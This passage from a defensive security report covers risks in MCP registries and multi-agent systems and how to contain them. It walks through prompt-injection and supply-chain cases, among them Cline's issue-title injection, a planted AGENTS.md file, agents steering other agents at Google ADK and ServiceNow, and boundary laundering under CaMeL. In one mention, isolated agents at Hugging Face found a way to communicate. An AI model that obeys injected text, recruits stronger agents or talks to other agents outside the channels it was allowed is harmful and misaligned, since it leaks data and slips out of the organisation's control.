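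The signature calculation doesn't depend on whether the card's text is true, so a card with a valid signature can still list skills the agent doesn't have or contain instructions for the orchestrator's model.

Signatures stop an outsider from altering a card in transit or publishing one in another company's name, if orchestrators require a signature and check it against the right key. They also let others hold the publisher responsible afterwards. But an attacker who breaks into a company and gets its signing key can issue a malicious card that passes the check, and orchestrators that already trust the company may accept it without further review.

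## How do malicious or altered servers get into a registry?

Suppose the example company's administrator copied the currency converter from the public MCP Registry. The converter may have been malicious from the start, or it may have been harmless when the administrator approved it and turned malicious later, which is called a rug pull. Someone might also have taken over the publisher's account. Registries run different checks at different stages, and most of these checks verify who published an entry, not what the server does.

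### Claiming a name

The official registry limits which names a publisher can use by requiring proof of control. The GitHub account "alice" can only publish under names that begin with io.github.alice. A domain's owner proves control by adding a record to the domain's settings or a file to its website. Most publishers use GitHub. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026), which followed the registry for 89 days, found that about 72% of names start with io.github.

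The maintainers have had to tighten this check. According to the MCP Registry documentation, only the owners of a GitHub organisation can now publish under its name, because ordinary members could otherwise publish or overwrite its servers. Versions of the registry software before 1.7.6 had a flaw, CVE-2026-44428, that let a rogue registry reuse a publisher's login to publish on another registry. PolicyLayer's *MCP Registry OIDC Token Replay* warns that companies hosting the software themselves were at higher risk than users of the public registry. If the example company runs its internal registry on this software, it needs version 1.7.6 or later.

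Proof of account ownership doesn't stop an attacker from choosing a name that resembles someone else's. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025, shortly before the official registry opened. On npm, one of the six, developers often add "-mcp" or "-mcp-server" to a product's name. Li and Gao found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in such additions, and in 80.6% of the groups the packages came from different maintainers. Many of these maintainers are probably honest developers who built connectors for the same product. But a user who sees "converter-mcp" and "converter-mcp-server" can't tell from the names which one the product's maker published.

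### Submitting an entry

A registry entry can point to a package the user installs or a remote server somebody else runs. For packages, the official registry checks for a matching server name inside, so a publisher can't simply claim another developer's code. MCP Registry's *Package Types* describes this check for container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run.

Before version 1.7.9, the registry skipped the check and accepted the entry if the site hosting an image replied that it was receiving too many requests. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* rates the severity at only 3.5 out of 10. The flaw let publishers attach their own names to images they didn't control, but it didn't let them change the images.

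Remote servers get no equivalent check. MCP Registry's *Remote Servers* states that the registry doesn't verify that a publisher controls the address in the entry, whichever login method the publisher uses. An attacker could therefore list a well-known company's real server under their own name, wait for people to install it, and change the address in a later version.

Publishers also give away access by accident. The catalogue mcp.so let developers submit an example configuration with their entry. Its template had a field for a GitHub token, and some developers filled in their own. Li and Gao found nine tokens in 5,659 configurations, five of which still worked in July 2025. Anyone who copied a working token could have put malicious tool descriptions into an honest developer's server without submitting anything to the registry. After Li and Gao reported the problem, a second search found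 only one token, and it had expired.

### Review

The official MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy* says users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry's maintainers ask anyone who finds a malicious server to report it to the package site and open an issue with them, so removal depends largely on somebody noticing.

To test how much registries review submissions, the security company OX submitted a proof-of-concept malicious server to 11 of them in April 2026. Nine accepted it, according to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* adds that the nine did so without any review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked the server, which leaves the outcome at one registry unexplained. OX sells security products and has an interest in alarming results, but this result is consistent with the official registry's own statements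 to users. The test measured whether registries would accept a malicious server, not how many they already contain.

### Installation

The application starts a local server by running a command on the user's machine. A malicious package can therefore do harm as soon as it starts, before a model reads its tool descriptions or calls a tool.

Most of OX's research concerned these launch commands. OX found products that let outsiders change the command and so run programs of their choice. It wanted Anthropic to restrict the commands in MCP's development kits. Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour expected and leaving it to developers to check what goes into a command. A launch command has to be able to start a program, but restricting the commands in the kits would have protected many products with one change.

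Installing a second server can also interfere with the first. When two servers offered tools with the same name, Li and Gao found that the coding application Cursor always ran the tool from whichever server came first in its configuration file, even if the model had picked the other one. A malicious server listed above a legitimate one could have received emails or queries meant for it. Li and Gao reported this to Cursor's developers, who classified it as a functional issue.

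The launch command may also determine which version runs. Li and Gao point out that a common command for npm packages fetches the newest version at every start if the configuration specifies "latest". With that setting, the company receives each update without anyone approving it.

### Updates

Nobody can alter a version's registry record after the publisher submits it, and any update needs a new version number, so researchers can compare a server's versions. Kraishan compared the descriptions, packages and endpoints (the network addresses of remote servers) across versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one version in August 2026.

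Of these servers, 51.1% had changed at least one of the three. Kraishan found silent drift in 40.6%, meaning that the entry's description or destination changed while its identifiers stayed the same. Much of this was harmless rewording, since 36.4% of the servers had edited their descriptions. These percentages exclude the majority of servers, which had published only one version. Silent drift affected about 17% of the whole registry.

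The more worrying group is the 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their names but moved their endpoint to a different host. Kraishan expects most were routine moves to a new provider, but a takeover would look the same in the registry, and MCP doesn't notify applications that have already installed the server. An application that looks up the address again will connect to the new host. One that saved the old address may keep using it, which could be just as dangerous if the publisher has given up that address and someone else has acquired it.

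Servers with silent drift had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity weakness in their code. Kraishan attributes both to careless development. If so, a frequently changing entry is a reason to inspect a server more closely, but it isn't evidence of an attack.

#### Why the registry can't show a changed tool

An administrator who compares two versions of a registry entry won't see whether the tool descriptions have changed, because none of the 72,606 version records in Kraishan's census has a field for tool definitions.

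If the converter is a remote server, its operator can rewrite a tool description on their own machine without changing the registry entry, version number or endpoint. The administrator could approve the converter on Monday, and on Tuesday it could send all four agents a poisoned description. If the converter is a local package, new tool definitions arrive with new code. The registry entry shows that update only if the publisher submits a new version, and even then it doesn't show what changed in the tools.

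For this reason, the 51.1% figure understates how much servers change. Kraishan proposes that the registry store tool definitions with each version. This would help with remote servers only if someone also compared the stored definitions with what the servers send.

#### How quickly entries change

Bharti rebuilt the registry's history from 120 snapshots taken between 30 April and 28 July 2026, while the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. Three quarters of the entries never changed during that time, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. Over 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed, including 3.3% whose descriptions changed.

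Bharti's study and Kraishan's census largely agree. Kraishan's higher figure, 51.1%, covers only servers with several versions. The 4,547 servers behind that figure are 21% of the full registry, close to the quarter that changed in Bharti's study, although the periods and the fields compared were not exactly the same.

Registry entries change most often when they are new. Among servers that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. Kraishan found the same pattern over a shorter period. At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they were first published. A server that an administrator approves on its first day may therefore be about to change.

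Past changes are a poor guide to which entries need rechecking. A reviewer who rechecked the 5% of servers whose descriptions had changed most often would catch about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, or only about 10% once new arrivals are included. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its text changes, and going through the whole catalogue at regular intervals.

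Bharti runs a scanner that publishes verdicts on registry entries, and so has an interest in showing that entries need regular rechecking. But the registry data behind the main results are public, and Bharti also reports a problem with the scanner. Of its 18,543 live verdicts, 747 applied to descriptions that were no longer published. About half of those were out of date from the start because the scanner had been reading an old copy of the registry. Outsiders can't check the scanner figures because the verdicts have not been released.

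Neither study observed the tool definitions that running servers send, so a registry entry that stayed the same for 89 days may belong to a server whose tools changed repeatedly during that time.

### Abandonment

When developers delete or rename their GitHub accounts, catalogues may keep listing the old addresses. Li and Gao found two ways an attacker could exploit this.

The first exploits dead links. GitHub makes the name of a deleted account available again after 90 days. Across four catalogues, Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links, 212 of which led to account names that anyone could register. An attacker could register one of these names, recreate the missing repository and fill it with malicious code. The catalogue entry would then work again and appear to belong to its original maintainer.

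The second affects links that still work. When a developer renames a GitHub account, GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one. If somebody else registers the old account name and creates a repository with the same name as the original, the redirect stops and visitors get that person's code. This was possible for 304 servers. In 139 cases, the developer had also submitted the server again under the new account, so users could find both entries and choose the vulnerable one.

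These figures count opportunities for takeover, not actual takeovers. The official registry requires publishers to log in, which should stop outsiders from updating an entry. But it may not stop someone who has registered an abandoned account name, because the login checks only who holds the name now, even if someone else held it when the entry first appeared.

Bharti looked for signs of name takeovers in the official registry. Names disappeared and came back 778 times, but the entry had changed in only 43 of those cases, and only 12 had a new description. Brief technical faults probably explain most of the cases with no change. The data don't show who controlled a name before and after it disappeared, so some of the 43 could be takeovers.

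Since early 2026, publishers have been able to mark a server version as deprecated or deleted in the MCP Registry. This helps people who are choosing a server, but applications that have already installed that version may keep using it. Even after a user removes a server from an application, old conversations can still mention its tools. When Li and Gao reopened old conversations in four applications, all four sometimes tried to call tools that no longer existed because the model had found them in the history. Those calls failed, but the model could then pick the wrong tool.

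### How common are dangerous entries?

For the census, Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of the registry's 21,643 servers and used a scanner to search it for patterns associated with eight kinds of weakness. Kraishan then checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged only 56% to be real, so the second column of percentages corrects for false alarms in each kind of weakness.

| Weakness | Severity | Servers flagged | After correction |
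|---|---|---|---|
| Open to network requests without proper access control | High | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Dependencies without a fixed version | Low | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Fetches addresses without checking them | Medium | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Command or code injection | High | 1.06% | 0.18% |
| Overly broad permissions | Medium | 0.88% | 0.21% |
| Careless handling of secrets | Medium | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Passes on a caller's login token | High | 0.68% | 0.54% |
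| Tool poisoning | High | 0% | – |

About 7.6% of the scanned servers had a high-severity weakness after correction, compared with 11.1% before correction. One person did all the labelling, so the correction depends on that person's judgement. The correction also can't account for the third of the registry whose code Kraishan couldn't get.

Nearly all of the 7.6% comes from servers that accept network requests too freely, which is usually a careless default rather than a sign of malice. These servers still matter to the example company because an attacker who broke into an honest publisher's server could change what it sends to every client.

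Popularity is a weak guide to which servers are safe. A server's number of GitHub stars had almost no correlation with its number of weaknesses. The scanner flagged a high-severity weakness in 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers. The rate was highest in the second least popular tenth, at 18.6%, with no steady trend in between.

Li and Gao used a different scanner on the catalogues they studied and found 833 servers with exploitable code and 18 with suspicious tool descriptions. Most of the 18 were demonstrations, including a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching security. Five others had descriptions instructing the model to call another tool by name. Their developers apparently didn't realise that an application might run a different tool with the same name.

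#### Rare in the registry, effective in the laboratory

The census found no tool poisoning, even though laboratory attacks often succeed. Wang and colleagues measured an average success rate of 36.5%, and Shaikh and Montaruli measured 22.9% on newer models. In Li and Gao's own tests in four real applications, poisoned descriptions got Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to misuse the applications' built-in tools every time, though they ran each combination only five times.

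The two kinds of study measure different things. A census estimates how often a server is poisoned, while a laboratory test puts a poisoned description in front of a model and measures what happens next. For a server chosen at random,

P(successful attack) = P(server is poisoned) × P(attack works, if the server is poisoned)

With no cases among 14,353 servers, Kraishan calculates an upper limit of about 0.027% for the first term. Multiplying this limit by Shaikh and Montaruli's 22.9% gives roughly one successful attack per 16,000 servers installed.

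The 0.027% figure is too reassuring because it covers only text the scanner could recognise. The scanner searched for blunt commands, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, hide something from the user or read a file of passwords. The persuasive description that Dai and colleagues wrote, which people found no more suspicious than an honest one, would probably have passed. A remote server can also send descriptions that don't appear in its public code. And since the scanner flagged no poisoning, Kraishan had no findings to check by hand, so nobody knows how accurate this part of the scanner is.

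Companies choose servers to meet particular needs. An attacker who knows that a company needs a currency converter can publish a malicious one with a convincing name, so the average rate of malicious servers across the registry is a poor measure of that company's risk.

### One entry, four agents

A poisoned converter in the example company's internal registry reaches all four agents directly, which security engineers call fan-out.

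Suppose each model has a 10% chance of following the planted instruction. That is then the chance that the HR agent, which can open payroll, follows it. An emailed instruction that needs two hand-offs, each with a 10% chance of success, would succeed only 1% of the time.

The chance that at least one of *m* agents follows the instruction, if each does so independently with probability *q*, is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

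If four agents each have a 10% chance of failing independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 34%. If all four use the same model and respond in the same way, that chance would be closer to 10%, but they would all fail together.

Cutting the links between agents would reduce the ticket agent's reach to two systems, but it wouldn't help here, because agents with rights to all seven would still receive the converter's description. A rug pull, in which the operator changes the description after the administrator has approved a harmless converter, would have the same effect. Each agent would receive the new text the next time it fetched the tool list.

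A shared registry also has an advantage, because one careful review protects all four agents. The company loses much of that advantage if it gives every agent every approved tool. The HR agent is probably the only one that needs to convert currencies, so loading the converter into the other three exposes five more systems for no benefit.

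## What has happened to real organisations?

The best-documented attacks on agents and registries involve fewer steps than the path from a stranger's email to payroll, and they provide different kinds of evidence. Some are demonstrations by researchers on systems they had set up themselves. Others are flaws in live products, with no sign that attackers used them. In a few cases, an attacker did get in.

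| Case | Date | Way in | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp, an email server | September 2025 | Malicious update | Actual compromise |
| Cline, a coding agent | January–February 2026 | Title of a bug report | Actual compromise |
| ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons | January–February 2026 | Malicious add-ons | Real attack, number of victims unknown |
| Planted instruction file | Reported October 2026 | File in a Downloads folder | Real attempt, blocked |
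| Smithery, a host for MCP servers | June 2025 | Server submission | Flaw, no known exploitation |
| Google's Agent Development Kit | June 2026 | Proposed code change | Flaw, no known exploitation |
| ServiceNow Now Assist | Reported November 2025 | Support ticket | Demonstration |

### postmark-mcp: a rug pull

The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the first 15 versions worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025.

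The package had no connection to Postmark, the email company. Postmark had not published its own server on npm, so the name was available. Koi found that the attacker had copied the code from Postmark's public repository and added the extra line.

The stolen emails could have included password resets, invoices and internal memos, but nobody has established how many organisations lost data. Koi guesses about 300, with 3,000 to 15,000 emails copied a day. It took a figure of 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth were in active use, each at a different organisation. But ThaiCERT gives a total of only about 1,643 downloads, and one company can download the same package many times. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, confirms that version 1.0.16 sent out email data.

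Koi contacted the developer, who didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. Existing installations kept copying emails until their users removed them. Postmark advised users to consider changing any credentials they had sent by email in the meantime.

The harmful line was in the server's code, so the attacker didn't need to deceive a model, and a scanner that looked for poisoned tool descriptions would have found nothing. If the example company's HR agent had sent payslips through this server, the attacker would have received them without accessing the payroll database.

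### Cline: from a bug report to developers' machines

Cline is a coding agent that developers install in their editor or run from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a second agent, based on Claude, to sort the bug reports and requests ("issues") that people post on the project's GitHub page. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue and the sorting agent could run commands on the machine it ran on.

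In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) showed that an instruction in an issue's title could get this agent to run an attacker's code. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the code in all of Khan's tests on a copy of the repository. The agent couldn't publish software or change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache (a store of files that automated jobs reuse) with the nightly job that published new versions. An attacker could plant files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them, and steal its publishing credentials.

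Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times but did not get a proper answer. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes.

By then somebody else had probably used the flaw. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) traced the attack to an issue that an unknown person opened late on 27 January, US Eastern time. Its wording closely followed that of Khan's test issues, which had been visible in a public copy of the repository.

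Cline then replaced its publishing credentials but deleted the wrong npm token. The management page it used to check showed no active tokens. On 10 February Khan forwarded an anonymous message claiming that stolen credentials still worked. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all. On 17 February someone used the npm token Cline had failed to delete to publish an altered version of its command-line program.

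The altered version was available for about eight hours. It also installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent from the AgentWorm experiments, on the user's machine. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, though the number of machines may differ.

The known harm was small. OpenClaw is legitimate software, the rest of the package matched the previous version, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data or altered its editor extensions. Bargury concludes that the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a point. Someone with the same token and worse intentions could have sent malware to the same users.

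Cline has since removed its AI sorting jobs, stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and given up long-lived npm tokens.

This is the strongest evidence that injected text can lead to lateral movement outside a laboratory. However, the attacker's second step went through the nightly job, which was ordinary software rather than another agent. The nightly job trusted files that the sorting agent's job could replace. A diagram of which agents communicate with one another would not have shown that link.

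### ClawHub: malicious add-ons in bulk

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons. In early February 2026, Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 add-ons and judged 341 of them malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of these used fake prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Apple computers. Secure Blink dates the first uploads to 27 January, so most of this happened in under a week.

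By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious add-ons among more than 10,700. The number of malicious add-ons had more than doubled, but their share had fallen from 12% to under 8% because the marketplace was growing even faster. Unit 42 cites a higher estimate from Bitdefender, that about 17% of the add-ons it analysed from the platform's first weeks were malicious.

These rates don't contradict Kraishan's census, which found no tool poisoning in the MCP Registry. Most of the ClawHub add-ons worked by getting malware installed, not by hiding instructions in a tool's description.

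Unit 42 points out that an add-on, like an MCP server, can act through accounts where the agent is already logged in. On an employee's computer, those might include the company's mail and code repository. The published counts cover the add-ons available, but not how many people installed one or what they lost.

OpenClaw's creator responded by letting users report suspicious add-ons, and ClawHub also added malware scanning, according to OpenClaw Launchpad's *ClawHub Malicious Skills Report*. Trend Micro found that some add-ons removed from ClawHub were still available in its GitHub repository and on other add-on sites.

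### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents load an instruction file from whatever folder they start in, much as OpenClaw loads its configuration file. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an attack on a customer that exploited this behaviour. Someone had planted an instruction file in the customer's Downloads folder. It looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but included an instruction to install a malicious npm package, which the agent tried to do.

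Forever's monitoring software blocked the installation before the package's code could run, and npm no longer offers the package. There was no known harm. Nobody knows how the file got there, but the company showed that a web page can save a file with any name and contents to that folder without the user clicking on anything.

In Forever's tests, OpenAI's Codex ran the attacker's command more than 90% of the time, according to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026). About half of Forever's customers had started a coding agent from the Downloads folder. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents and that these figures are its own.

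Removing one package doesn't fix the weakness, because the agents read instruction files by design. NVIDIA demonstrated another way to plant such a file, using a malicious software library that checked whether Codex was running and, if so, wrote one for it. The file contained instructions to add an unwanted delay to the user's programs and not to mention it.

### Smithery: one stolen token, 3,000 servers

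Smithery is an MCP registry that also runs many of the servers it lists. To add a server, a developer submitted code and a configuration file, and Smithery built the server on its own machine. On 10 June 2025, researchers at the security company GitGuardian discovered that the configuration file could make the build include files from outside the developer's code.

They used this to read files on the build machine and found a login token for Smithery's cloud provider. Smithery needed the token only to store packaged servers, but the token also gave control over the machines that ran them. It covered 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers and some of them part of Smithery's own infrastructure. The researchers confirmed that they could run commands on a hosted server. They also recorded the server's incoming traffic and captured an API key that a client had sent so that the server could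 use an outside service.

An attacker could have collected such keys from thousands of customers, or changed what the servers sent to customers' models. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had done either. It reported the problem to Smithery on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token the next day and finished the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian published its account four months later.

For the example company, this would have been fan-out on a much larger scale. Its administrator might have reviewed a hosted server carefully and still lost the keys that the agents sent to it, because the weakness was in the host.

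### Google's development kit: a public agent and a private one

In June 2026, Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security found a flaw that let one agent steer another. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two agents that worked in the public GitHub repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. One sorted proposed code changes, which anyone could submit. The other had more authority and was supposed to respond only to trusted members of the project.

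The sorting agent posted comments from an account that GitHub listed as a trusted collaborator. If a stranger's text got the sorting agent to write a comment addressed to the second agent, the second agent treated the comment as a request from a trusted person. This is a confused deputy problem, and the access check worked as designed.

Lisichkin tested the attack on a copy of the arrangement. The sorting agent ignored the planted text at first, but complied once Lisichkin had rewritten it to look like part of the project's contribution rules. Lisichkin could then use the second agent to obtain a token that allowed its holder to edit maintainers' comments and post favourable reviews. An attacker could have used the token to make a malicious change look as if people had already checked it, but a maintainer would still have had to accept the change.

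Google made the repository harder to attack but paid no reward, because the attack depended on deceiving that maintainer.

Soon after the first discovery, the maintainers added another pair of agents with the same weakness. One analysed new issues from the public, and the other wrote fixes when a trusted account asked. This time, someone could have reached the bot's long-lived GitHub token and a key to Google Cloud just by opening an issue. Lisichkin reported it on 5 June, the maintainers had removed both jobs by 2 July, and Google confirmed the fix on 21 July. Google considered the impact limited because new code also goes through an internal review.

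Pillar presents this as the first practical case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a real production environment. The flawed setup was in production, but Lisichkin ran the full attack only on a copy. Other people had tried to inject text into the live sorting agent, and at least one got it to repeat a marker, but there is no evidence that any of them reached the second agent. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026) lists the case in an AI incident monitor, so an entry there doesn't necessarily mean an attacker harmed anyone.

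A month earlier, *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) had reported a flaw in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. An outsider could take over the software's whole supply chain just by opening a public issue, and Pillar gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. This attack did not need a second agent, whereas the first pair of agents in the development kit only let an attacker deceive a maintainer.

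### ServiceNow: an agent that recruits a stronger one

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and share work. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni showed how someone with almost no permissions could use a ticket to exploit this feature and attack an administrator.

Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's. The user's ticket contained an instruction to copy the text of a restricted ticket. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the new ticket. That agent only had tools for reading and summarising, so it recruited a second agent that could change records, and the second agent copied the restricted text into the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other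 tests, the agents gave the attacker's account the administrator role or sent records out by email.

By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of whoever started the task. The second agent therefore used its tool with the administrator's rights, and giving the agent fewer rights of its own would not have stopped the attack.

Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that this was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". Agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team and could discover one another unless someone changed the settings. ServiceNow confirmed that it intended this behaviour and clarified its documentation, so customers have to make any changes themselves. AppOmni recommends splitting agents into separate teams and requiring human approval for powerful tools.

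AppOmni ran the test on its own installation, and the attack needs tools that run without approval. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents. It didn't identify any customer attacked this way, but the default settings make the demonstration more relevant than one that needs an unusual configuration.

CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* covers a separate finding. An attacker who could already impersonate an administrator could make the break-in worse by using one of ServiceNow's built-in agents to create a new administrator account.

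### How often do attacks move between systems?

The two cases of one agent steering another, at Google and ServiceNow, were both demonstrations by researchers in their own set-ups. The attackers behind postmark-mcp and Cline succeeded through a package update and a shared cache. Agent-to-agent movement is therefore plausible in real products, but the attackers in the confirmed compromises didn't need it.

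*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count. It lists 36 attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and records which of seven stages, from first access to final harm, each one reached. Lateral movement is the sixth stage.

| Period | Cases listed | Reached lateral movement |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 8 |

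The eight in the last row are out of all 21 cases from that period. The paper's abstract also mentions 21 attacks, but those passed through four or more stages and come from more than one period.

All eight were demonstrations by researchers, so the figure doesn't mean that 38% of attacks on companies spread to other systems. Brodt and colleagues describe their cases as "prominent" but don't explain how they chose them. Researchers who publish a new attack have good reason to show it going as far as possible. The apparent rise since 2024 is also weak evidence, because two more cases in 2024 would have put that year's share at 42%.

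Their definition of lateral movement is also broad, and includes spreading to other users and using wide permissions to operate other applications on the same device. One of the eight cases is a calendar invitation that led Google Assistant to control smart-home equipment, which is a security problem but not really movement through a company. One of the three cases from 2024 is Lee and Tiwari's experiment with self-copying text. The list ends just before the altered version of Cline appeared.

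### Attackers with agents of their own

In all these cases, the attacker targeted agents or add-ons that someone else had chosen. Attackers can also use their own agents. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), a Unit 42 report from November, describes campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate break-ins across several platforms. The agents relied on standard tools but left distinctive traces. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate.

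An attacker can use an AI agent against a company that has none of its own. The agent could break into the example company through an unpatched server or a stolen password, then search the network for payroll much as a human intruder would. Neither cutting the link between the ticket agent and the knowledge agent nor carefully reviewing the tool registry would stop it. A rise in such attacks is therefore not evidence that companies' own agents are passing malicious instructions to one another, even when reports about both use the terms "AI agents" and "lateral movement".

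## Which boundaries would contain a compromised agent?

Even the most resistant models in the tests so far sometimes followed a planted instruction, so a company has to plan for an agent that an attacker already influences. Segmentation limits the spread of such a compromise by dividing agents, networks and permissions. A company can divide them in four ways.

| Kind of rule | What it limits | What it misses | Main cost |
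|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Which machines an agent or tool server can contact | Harmful requests over a permitted connection | Address lists that someone has to maintain |
| Communication | Which agents may call which others for a task | Harmful content in a permitted call | Jobs that nobody foresaw stop working |
| Information flow | What outside material may influence, and who may see private data | Influence that carries no label | Legitimate work blocked as labels spread |
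| Permission | What each agent may do for this task | Misuse of rights the task really needs | Precise task descriptions and a new token at each hand-off |

All four boundaries have to operate outside the model. The company could instruct the HR agent never to discuss payroll with the knowledge agent, but text that misleads the model may also lead it to ignore that instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a model's choice of action as a proposal, which separate software accepts or rejects.

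### Network rules

The company can keep injected text from steering the knowledge agent's page-fetching tool to internal pages by setting a network rule on the machine that runs the tool server. The rule allows connections to the wiki and the public internet and blocks all other internal addresses. A forbidden request then fails even if the model makes it and the server accepts it. Such a rule should also contain the redirect flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox, because the network applies the rule to the final address after any redirect.

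Most tool servers need to reach only a few destinations, so they suit this treatment well, but many have far more access than they need. Bühler and colleagues, cited by Surapani and colleagues, found that MCP servers often run with broad access to their host machine. Their proposed system, AgentBound, restricts a server to a declared list of permissions without changing its code.

A permitted connection can still carry a harmful request. The deployment agent needs its connection to the production cluster, and the connection looks the same whether an engineer or a stranger's email prompted the command. A server like postmark-mcp could copy every message to an attacker even if it could contact only its email provider. Surapani and colleagues point out that a sandbox may stop a command that wipes a disk but can't determine whether the user's task authorises a particular email.

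Network rules are easy to introduce because companies already have firewalls, but they are harder to apply to tools that need the open internet. If the page-fetching tool can contact any public site, an attacker can have stolen data sent to any of them. Limiting the tool to approved sites stops some links in the wiki from working, and somebody has to handle requests for exceptions.

Traditional network security also tends to trust whatever is already inside the network. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* that models working together create openings for lateral movement that perimeter defences don't address. They favour zero trust, in which the system checks every data request, tool call and message, even from components that have passed earlier checks. For agents, this means having rules about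 which agents may call which others.

### Communication rules

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious search agent asked every other agent on the same platform to help unlock the front door. The search agent had no access to the lock, but the smart-lock agent did, and opened it. The search agent had no reason to call the smart-lock agent, so a rule against such calls would have stopped the attack without anyone having to recognise the message as malicious.

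Developers can already write rules of this kind in the agent framework AG2. Each policy specifies the source and destination agents, how to detect a violation (with a text pattern or a model), and whether to block the message or mask part of it.

A permanent list of allowed calls is a coarse control, because the knowledge agent sometimes needs the HR agent. The company could instead set a list for each type of task. For a customer's fault report, the list might allow the ticket agent to call the knowledge agent, and the knowledge agent to call the deployment agent, but allow no calls to the HR agent. The stranger could then no longer reach payroll, but could still reach the other six systems.

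Those six show what communication rules miss. Yang and colleagues describe the usual attack path in CFH-Hard, a set of test attacks on multi-agent systems. Trusted agents relay outside content to an agent that can run code or send email. Each call may be valid for its immediate sender, so the violation is clear only from the whole path.

If the orchestrator's model picks the next agent after reading a web page, a fake error message on the page can affect the choice, as it did in Triedman and colleagues' experiments. A stricter system fixes the sequence of calls before any outside text arrives.

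### Fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) contains a compromise within a single agent by splitting the agent's work between two models. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program containing every tool call and any conditions. It never reads what the tools return. A quarantined model reads that material and can summarise it or pick out a date, but it has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the company's policies before each call. A hostile email can still corrupt a summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

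Putting CaMeL in every agent doesn't make the whole system safe. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

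The orchestrator and the database agent followed their plans. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the entire message as a request from its user. The model wrote a plan with an extra step, and the data was sent out by email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another.

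The paper also proves that the problem arises in any system with at least two agents where parents call sub-agents as tools and at least one tool returns untrusted text. The proof assumes that users can ask an agent to use a tool and pass on the result.

- If the agent with the untrusted tool has a sub-agent, some request will make it use the tool and then instruct the sub-agent according to the result.
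- If that agent is itself a sub-agent, it can return the result to its parent, which can build the result into its next instruction to the same sub-agent.

In both cases, outside text helps determine an agent's plan even though every agent runs CaMeL correctly. The proof shows only that some requests are unsafe.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. One carries the instruction, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's program can use but its planning model can't read. Each value is sent with a record of where it came from.

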